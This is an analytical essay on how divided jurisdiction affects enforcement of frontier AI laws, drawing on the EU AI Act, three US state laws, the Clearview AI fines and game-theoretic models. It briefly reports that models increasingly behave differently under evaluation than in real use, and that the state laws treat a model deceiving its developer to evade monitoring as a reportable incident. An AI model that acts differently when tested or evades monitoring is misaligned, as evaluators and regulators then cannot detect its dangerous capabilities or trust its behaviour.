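# Jurisdictional fragmentation and the enforcement of frontier AI regulation

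## Who can regulate a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies train these models, most of them American and most of the rest Chinese. Far more public bodies claim some authority over these companies: national governments, the European Union, several US states and, within each of these, agencies with their own statutes and staff. A jurisdiction is a territory or body with legal authority to make rules, judge cases or compel compliance. Fragmentation is the division of authority over the same activity among several jurisdictions or agencies. AI policy researchers disagree about whether fragmentation makes the rules for frontier AI harder or easier to enforce, and much of the disagreement depends on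 what a particular authority can do to a particular company.

### How laws identify frontier AI

Legislators have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training as the legal test, which a company can calculate for itself. "The most capable models" is a poor test because a company has to know before it starts training whether a duty will apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

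Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's top tier, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the first training run. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

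California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold ten times higher, again including later fine-tuning (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

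That factor of ten changes which developers the law covers, though it is hard to say by how much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, used estimates by the research group Epoch AI and found three models above 10^26 in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, California's law would not cover Anthropic or Google, which probably reflects gaps in the public estimates more than the size of the companies' training runs. Because the companies hold the real numbers, a regulator can depend on a developer's own records even to find out whether the law covers that developer. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether outsiders could verify them.

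### The powers to make rules, to judge and to compel

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law, describes them as the powers to prescribe (make law apply to a person or activity), adjudicate (subject someone to a court or tribunal) and enforce (compel compliance or punish noncompliance). Different rules govern each power, so a country can have one without another.

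A country's power to prescribe, or make rules, covers conduct on its territory and conduct abroad that has substantial effects there. It may also regulate its own nationals anywhere and, within limits, acts that injure its nationals or threaten its vital interests. Any country may regulate a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, wherever they occur. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that the latest edition of the standard American summary of this law places these grounds under one requirement, a "genuine connection" between the country and what it regulates. He regrets that the drafters did not define how strong the connection must be.

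The American Society of International Law describes enforcement as "primarily territorial". The United States may use assets within its territory to satisfy a foreign judgment, but it may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American one. Its investigators may not work in another country without that country's consent.

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells facial recognition to police forces, is the clearest example of a company caught between the two. It is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer would face the same legal problem. Clearview collected billions of photographs from the public internet, including many of Europeans. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies anywhere that process the data of people in the EU, and the Dutch regulator based its findings on that connection. According to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*,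 a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, the company had processed the data of people in the Netherlands without a legal basis.

European regulators took the view that the GDPR applied to Clearview. Greece fined the company €20 million in July 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and issued four orders. According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), those orders effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU. With the French and Italian fines, the total reached roughly €100 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to a joint investigation by two newsrooms reported in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025).

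Clearview had no office or assets in the EU and had never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires. Greece sent its penalty notice through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but a consular document records that nobody from the company came to collect it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. No treaty obliges American courts to collect a European administrative fine. Clearview's chief legal officer told Reuters that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was "unenforceable" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

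Britain has not yet reached the stage of collecting its fine from Clearview. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides have since fought over whether British law applies to it at all. The Upper Tribunal found for the regulator on that question in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It then allowed Clearview to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company told the appeal court its product does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. That fear would be odd if nobody could enforce the order, so a final court judgment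 may have some effect abroad even when a fine does not.

Enforcement can be slow even when a regulator can reach the company. Ireland regulates the European operations of several large technology companies, and its data protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the amount collected at barely €20 million. An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Companies such as Google and Meta have a European business that a court can reach, so the obstacle in Ireland is delay, whereas Greece has no payment to wait for.

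Most frontier developers are closer to Google's position than to Clearview's. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act covers only models on the EU market, so a developer covered by it will usually have European customers to lose. But a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download can be on that market with little business there to lose.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

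Authority to regulate a frontier AI developer can be divided among countries, between a federation and its members, or among the agencies of one government, and the effects differ in each case.

Among countries, no authority can overrule another. Greece and the Netherlands both apply the GDPR, but each collects fines under its own national law, and Greek officials told Solomon that they were asking their counterparts whether anyone had found a way to make Clearview pay. Within a federation, the higher level of government can remove the lower level's authority. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it, and it preempts rules on the same subject that the state's cities and counties have adopted since January 2025. The federal government has shown some willingness to use this power. According to CSIS, a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force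 to challenge US states' AI laws in court.

Agencies of one government can fail to coordinate even though they share a legislature and usually a budget. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious incidents, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The statute allows the office to share its reports with other state agencies but does not require it to.

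Regulators' jurisdictions can overlap. An American developer may answer to a federal agency, a California agency, the European Commission, and the data protection authority of any European country where people use its model.

### The developers and the bodies around them

The table shows the main actors in late 2026 by home country or region, and is not exhaustive. A company's home is the country of its parent, so Google's DeepMind laboratory counts as American even though it is in London.

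| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | Mistral (France) | – |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Nvidia (chip design); Amazon, Microsoft, Google (cloud) | Huawei (chips); Alibaba (cloud) | ASML (Netherlands, chip-making machines) | TSMC (Taiwan, chip manufacture) |
| Outside evaluators | CAISI (government), METR (non-profit) | Concordia AI | UK AI Security Institute (government) | – |
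| Authorities with a claim | Federal agencies; California, New York, Illinois | Cyberspace Administration of China | The Commission's AI Office; national regulators in the EU and UK | Regulators wherever people use the models |

An outside evaluator tests a developer's models or investigates incidents, and need not have legal power. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Training frontier models depends on chips and data centres, so a government with authority over a supplier of either can also put pressure on the developers that buy from it.

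The upper rows of the table are short because only "a handful of firms", in the words of CSIS, have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep developing more capable models. Much the same companies argue with legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. As another rough measure, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework describes how a company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models.

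Use is spread much more widely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses them, although the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries with low use can still be harmed, since an attacker can use a model in one country to break into a hospital's computers in another. Well over a hundred countries could therefore claim the power to regulate a frontier developer on the ground that its models have effects on their territory, but very few of them can reach the developer's staff, servers or bank accounts.

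The home country has all of these, and it can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### Five steps of enforcement

To enforce a rule against a company, an authority has to learn of the breach, obtain evidence, establish that the company had a legal duty, impose a consequence, and get the company to behave differently. It helps to consider these five steps separately because an authority may be strong at one and powerless at the next.

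To learn of a breach, a regulator needs technical access or a report from someone who has it. Campaigners outside Clearview could find out what it was doing, and their complaints helped start the European cases. But much of what could go wrong with a frontier model happens on the developer's machines, where only its employees or an invited evaluator would see it. Laws such as SB 53 therefore require developers to report incidents, and they protect employees who raise concerns. Even access may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators can miss a dangerous capability before release.

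To gather evidence, an investigator needs the logs, the model and people who can interpret them, as well as a legal right to demand them. That right normally ends at the border, so a foreign regulator must ask the developer, or the developer's government, to cooperate. According to Solomon, France reportedly tried this with Clearview by approaching the US Federal Trade Commission. Whether such a request succeeds depends on what the other regulator is willing and legally able to do.

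Establishing a duty is a matter of law alone. A court must agree that some rule covers both the company and the conduct. This step can take up most of the time enforcement takes. Clearview and the regulator were still arguing about it more than four years after the British fine.

To penalise a company, a regulator needs legal authority and enough leverage to enforce the penalty. Leverage is whatever the company stands to lose in that jurisdiction, such as money in a bank, staff, customers, a licence or a supply of chips. A regulator with no leverage over the company can pursue people or organisations connected to it that are within reach. The Dutch data protection authority warned Dutch organisations that they risked penalties for using Clearview, and began to examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. In Austria, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that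 could expose executives to prison, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. That may do little to deter executives who never travel to Europe.

Whether a regulator can change a company's conduct depends mostly on leverage, and a company may pay a fine without changing what it does. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes the Dutch regulator's complaint that Clearview "does not seem to adapt its conduct" after earlier penalties. Sometimes there is also a technical obstacle. Clearview's former chief executive said that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show who is French. A developer that has published its model for download can make the same excuse with more justification, since it cannot recall the copies.

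## Why more regulators can help or hinder

The four EU countries that fined Clearview had collected nothing by April 2025, but a single European regulator would have had no better way to make it pay. The number of regulators may matter more for frontier developers, which usually have more to lose. Scholars of public administration, economics and law developed most of the arguments for and against having more regulators long before anyone applied them to AI, and a few of the arguments can be written as short calculations.

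### Several regulators as backups

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau recalls asking a pilot how he had landed an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot said he had compensated with other features of the aircraft.

Landau wanted public agencies to have the same protection. Reformers of his day treated overlap between agencies as waste and wanted each task given to exactly one office, which would then have to be extremely reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in 1956 that engineers could build a dependable machine from undependable parts by duplicating them. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau applying this to government. He argued that the chance of failure falls exponentially as backups increase, so the cost may be manageable.

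Overlap also lets agencies compare themselves with one another. Acquisition Talk, a blog about defence procurement, gives the example of American rocket launches. The Department of Defense was paying an average of more than $400 million a launch, and could not tell that this was too much until a second company offered launches for under $100 million.

For regulators, the simplest version of Landau's argument concerns detection. If each of n regulators independently detects a breach with probability p, the probability that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, one regulator detects 20% of breaches, two detect 36% and five detect 67%. Each additional regulator helps less than the one before, with the second adding 16 percentage points and the fifth adding 8.

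Engineers have learned to distrust the assumption that redundant parts fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

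Regulators of frontier AI could fail together in much the same way, because developers disclose only part of what they learn from internal tests (Bengio et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). If five regulators rely on the same incident report and the developer leaves something out, all five miss it. The probability of detection then stays at 20%, however many regulators receive the report.

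Most real cases probably fall between 20% and 67%. Suppose that half of all breaches leave no trace outside the developer, and that each regulator independently detects 40% of the other half. One regulator still detects 20% of all breaches. Five detect 46%, and even a hundred could not detect more than 50%. A regulator with a different source of information, such as an employee willing to talk or the logs of a victim's server, would then help more than several extra regulators that only read the developer's reports.

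Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Downer recounts how US aviation officials criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995 because part of it was a backup that could have been broken for a long time before a pilot needed it. If a regulator has never used its power to inspect a developer, that power may also have flaws that no one has noticed.

People, unlike engines, change their behaviour when they know they have a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), argued that adding guards to nuclear plants could make the plants less secure, because the guards may share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these mechanisms, including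 shared weakness. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, reported some evidence of related problems at American plants, including damage to guards' morale, but noted that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

More regulators also make more false accusations. If five independent regulators each have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant developer, that developer has a 23% chance of being wrongly accused at least once. Bednar (2012) warns in *Redundancy*, a chapter of her book on federations, that frustration with a federation grows when its safeguards punish too often.

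### Experiments, trust and capture

A second argument for having many regulators is that they can try different rules. In 1932 the judge Louis Brandeis wrote in a dissent that a US state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Other states can then copy what works, as New York did when it passed a frontier AI law similar to California's.

Governments may experiment less when they can easily copy each other's policies. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians have little reason to try a risky policy when they can wait and adopt one that has worked elsewhere.

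Governments may also copy a policy before anyone knows whether it works. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, began in British financial regulation in 2016. Ahern (2025) reports in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that some 70% of EU countries had them by 2024, but she found little empirical research on their effects. The EU AI Act requires member countries to set up sandboxes for AI, and Ahern fears that companies will choose a sandbox according to how each country interprets the Act.

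Elinor Ostrom made a broader case for many authorities in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*. She favoured polycentric governance, in which several independent centres of decision take account of one another. She argued that a single global policy is unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and companies to succeed. Relying on one unit of government is also weak because others free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to someone else. Efforts at several levels can start sooner and let governments compare methods.

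*Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, describes studies of American policing in which metropolitan areas were more efficient when they had many separate forces for direct services such as patrol, but few providers of support services such as crime laboratories. The same mixture may suit AI regulation, because many authorities could take complaints and watch for harm, but few could maintain a laboratory able to test a frontier model.

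A system with many authorities is polycentric in Ostrom's sense only if those authorities adjust to one another. Regulators who never exchange information would fail that test. *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis, 2016) defines polycentric governance by its structure, process and outcome.

Several regulators may also be harder to capture than one. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. A company that has won over one regulator still has to deal with the others. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies have aims of their own. Extra agencies can help her when the agencies' aims differ from hers. They help less if even one agency largely agrees with her, and she may not need them if she can take the task away from an agency that disappoints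 her.

No one has that last power over sovereign countries, so this argument for several regulators is stronger between countries than within one government. The developer's home country may also have the most to gain from the company's success, so a foreign regulator has less reason to protect the company, although it usually has less leverage over the developer.

### How one strict rule can spread

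A strict regulator can change what a company does outside the regulator's territory if the company finds it cheaper to make one product for all markets than separate versions. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, named this after the EU, whose rules on matters such as chemicals and privacy many companies follow worldwide. According to the paper, the regulator also needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones, and it must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.

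In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) wrote that European AI rules might spread because companies choose to apply them everywhere (a *de facto* effect) or because other governments copy them into law (a *de jure* effect). They expected both for parts of the EU's rules, and thought the *de facto* effect especially likely among large American technology companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared and before the EU settled its rules for general-purpose models, so their forecast is only indirect evidence about frontier AI.

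The cost of separate versions depends on what a rule covers. A developer can switch off a feature for European users fairly cheaply, but training a frontier model twice would be very expensive. European rules about training or pre-release tests are therefore more likely to affect the model that everyone uses. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, as Meta announced in 2024 that it would do with a model that handles images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

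A rule can spread to other countries without giving their regulators the power to enforce it. If a developer adopts European safety procedures worldwide and later drops them outside Europe, the earlier adoption gives a regulator in Kenya no additional legal power over the developer.

### When a company can leave

A company that can choose where to sell or operate can also choose among regulators. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule applies. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to compete for national advantage, and that companies exploit this competition. Governments then have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues expect groups of countries with similar interests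 to agree on common rules, but doubt that agreement will go much further.

Arbitrage is most damaging where everyone's safety depends on the weakest authority. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low island on which each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. If ten jurisdictions each independently close a regulatory gap with probability 0.9, all ten close it only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. For a 90% chance that no gap remains, each jurisdiction would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

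This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a company can use a gap anywhere to do what it wants. A developer that publishes a model for download comes close to this, since people everywhere can use the model once it is online. A developer that sells access through its own servers has less freedom. It can register a subsidiary abroad, but moving data centres and staff is slow, and leaving a market means losing its customers there.

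Hirshleifer contrasted the sea wall with a group of missile batteries that fire at one incoming missile. A single hit is enough, so the best battery determines the result. Economists call this a best-shot problem. Regulation resembles it when one authority can make a developer correct a model for all its users. Many weak regulators are then a poor substitute for a strong one. If ten regulators each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%, whereas one capable regulator might have a 90% chance.

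Companies that answer to several regulators also face several sets of compliance costs. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies are unsure which of the overlapping AI rules and standards apply to them, and whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's philanthropic arm funded the paper, and Google would gain from simpler rules. Some independent support comes from a study of Chinese public-private partnerships, *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues), which found that overlapping bureaucracies were associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. This finding makes the mechanism plausible, but we can't infer much from it about how large the costs are for an AI developer.

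Regulators can reduce these costs by accepting the same forms, tests and reports. But if five regulators accept one report, all five lack the information it omits, and the probability of detection may fall back towards 20%. It would fall less if the regulators used common forms but each kept its own power to ask further questions.

### When each regulator waits for another

One capable regulator is enough only if it acts. Investigating a developer takes money and staff, and it may annoy the developer's home government. If the investigation succeeds, other countries benefit without paying for it.

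*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem mathematically. Each of n players gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A regulator that acts gets b − c for certain. If it waits, it gets b unless all the others wait too. If each of the others waits with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

In equilibrium, where no regulator can do better by changing its own behaviour, acting and waiting have the same expected payoff. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the probability that each regulator waits, q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n wait is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

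If the cost of acting is 30% of the benefit, each of two regulators acts 70% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 9%. With five regulators, each acts 26% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 22%. A lone regulator would always act, because it would have no one else to rely on.

Diekmann's result assumes that the regulators are identical, decide at the same time and cannot consult each other. In laboratory experiments, *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to its prediction. The model is therefore a better guide to how much effort each regulator will make than to whether all of them will do nothing. In Ting's model of government agencies, too, collective action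 problems can make several agencies less effective than one.

The dilemma also has equilibria in which one regulator always acts and the others rely on it. A law or an agreement can create such an equilibrium by naming the authority that must act first. Some regulators would act without this requirement. An elected attorney general, for example, may welcome the publicity of suing a famous company, and if several feel the same way, the developer faces too many cases.

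### When there are more developers

The number of developers matters too, because competition can give each one a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The level of enmity between teams can vary, and at full enmity a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

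Extra teams increase the danger most clearly when taking risks matters more than skill. In one version of the model, enmity is complete and each team knows only its own skill, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at its skill divided by the number of teams, capped at 1. If μ = 1, a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest, and the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

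If μ = 10, skill matters much more, and the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, so extra teams now reduce the risk instead of increasing it. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilful than the best of two, and a team that knows it is very skilful can take full precautions and still expect to win.

This reversal depends on what the teams know. If they know everyone's skill, or nobody's, extra teams never make the race safer, and a greater role for skill weakens their effect without reversing it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is awkward for supporters of transparency, although a rule could require developers to disclose their precautions without disclosing how far ahead they are.

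The model has one race, one winner and no regulator. Real developers release models repeatedly and share a market, so the model fits a race for a decisive breakthrough better than ordinary commercial competition. An enforced minimum level of safety would remove the advantage of going below it. But if one serious competitor worked where nobody enforced the minimum, the others would again have a reason to cut corners. The racing problem would then become a weakest-link problem among the few countries with leading developers. Governments face similar pressure. Bengio and colleagues observe that a country may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not taking comparable measures.

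### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a central organisation for AI with a collection of separate ones, weighing six considerations.

A central body would have more authority in disputes with other institutions, and countries with small budgets would have only one set of meetings to attend. But it would probably be slow and brittle, because it would take years to create, may be hard to change, and would have no ready replacement if it failed. It would also face a trade-off between strict rules, which deter countries from joining, and rules that every country will accept, which tend to be weak.

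The remaining two considerations depend on how the central body is designed. It might prevent forum shopping, in which countries take an issue to whichever institution suits them, but forum shopping can sometimes break a deadlock. It might also coordinate policy better, though separate institutions sometimes learn to coordinate themselves. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a badly designed one, once entrenched, could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or proving inadequate.

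Their comparison concerns international organisations, which rarely enforce rules against companies directly. Bengio and colleagues come closer to the problem of enforcement, and they also see both benefits and drawbacks in coordination. They write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, companies that relocate to avoid strict rules, and incompatible national standards. But coordination also limits sovereignty, reduces experimentation and can require long negotiations. They leave open where countries need coordination and what form it should take.

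The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a comparison of national AI policies, accepts that different rules can reflect legitimate differences in risk, capacity and history. It regards fragmentation as a problem when it prevents a common minimum of protection. Under this test, many regulators could set different rules above the minimum, but the index does not specify who would enforce the minimum against a company that ignored it.

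### Four questions for the cases

The table shows each calculation for the same numbers of regulators, using the probabilities given above. A high percentage is good in every row except the volunteer's dilemma.

| Outcome | 1 regulator | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detects a breach, with independent sources | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| At least one detects a breach, with one shared source | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
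| Nobody acts (volunteer's dilemma) | 0% | 9% | 22% | 26% |
| Every jurisdiction closes the gap (weakest link) | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for frontier AI. The direction of the effect in each row is more informative, and it depends on facts a reader can look for in a real case.

How independent regulators are of one another depends on where their evidence comes from. Two agencies in different countries that both rely on the developer's account may be less independent than two agencies in the same city if one of those has its own access to the model.

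If a company can move to a weaker jurisdiction and keep its users, it can exploit any gap between regulators. But if leaving would mean losing an important market, a strict regulator can maintain its requirements even when others are lax.

One capable enforcer may be enough if the developer still controls the model and a single order can change what happens everywhere, but not if the model is already on thousands of other people's computers. Even a capable enforcer may prefer to protect a domestic company, in which case a second enforcer is a useful backup.

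A regulator that has the legal power to act, but no duty to, can wait for another to act first. A duty to open an investigation, with a deadline and a budget, makes waiting harder.

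## California, New York and Illinois: similar laws, separate enforcers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier AI developers. Each law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can sue developers that break it. None of the laws requires the attorney general to investigate, so each attorney general could wait for the others to act. The three laws cover the same few companies and have much the same wording, so they are a good test of what a second or third enforcer adds.

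### The three laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's most demanding duties start in 2028.

The table compares the laws as enacted, using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

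| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, since January 2026 | Large developers, from January 2027 | Large developers, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
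| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No clause | Yes |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year from January 2027, with a share of the agency's costs |
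| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Federal rule accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to New York | For the whole act, if the federal rule requires audits |

All three laws list the same ten topics for the safety framework, including protection against theft and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what the framework says about each topic and must then follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

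The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer must report harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), if this kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a thief copied a frontier model and sold it, the developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft as long as nobody was physically harmed.

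Every frontier developer must report these incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to. A company with less than $500 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold, hide a serious incident and owe no penalty under any of the three laws.

The agencies differ more than the duties do. California and Illinois assigned oversight to their emergency agencies, while New York assigned it to its financial regulator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York regulator also has broad power to make rules. The New York office can demand information that the statute does not list, such as a follow-up account after an incident. New York and Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that have registered. California has no register, but its officials can use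 the other two to see which companies consider themselves covered.

California has the most detailed remedies for whistleblowers. An employee responsible for managing these risks may report concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If the company retaliates, a court can order it to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Illinois' act protects whistleblowers but lacks these remedies, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

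### How the laws came to match

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to propose something else. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which drew on the experts' report. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

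New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The two bills were already similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She complained that the draft would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

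The amending bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the main part of the act and replaced it with a version of California's text. The opening declarations also match, with each legislature finding that its own state "is leading the world" in AI innovation and research.

New York's final version drops the audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, but keeps the 72-hour deadline, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the amendments replaced that test with California's, MultiState adds.

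CSIS found the same pattern when it compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, six of them bills from US states. The heaviest bills failed, and more moderate ones, close to what companies were already doing, became law. A duty to hire an outside evaluator entered SB 53 in July 2025 and was gone from the final text. New York dropped a similar duty after what CSIS calls fierce opposition, while Illinois kept one. (CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026 and gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the enacted text has 72 hours.)

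New York's legislature had the amending bill before it on 8 January 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for a week and could not yet have proved itself. Illinois acted six months later, but California will not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. CSIS describes the states as laboratories of democracy, after Brandeis, but when New York and Illinois acted, they could have learned which provisions a governor would sign and very little about which ones prevent harm.

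They could also have learned from the California experts' report, but according to CSIS, New York removed two of the report's proposals, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Lobbying explains this better than learning does. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that gave legislators their views, and Anthropic had published its own framework as a recommendation to them.

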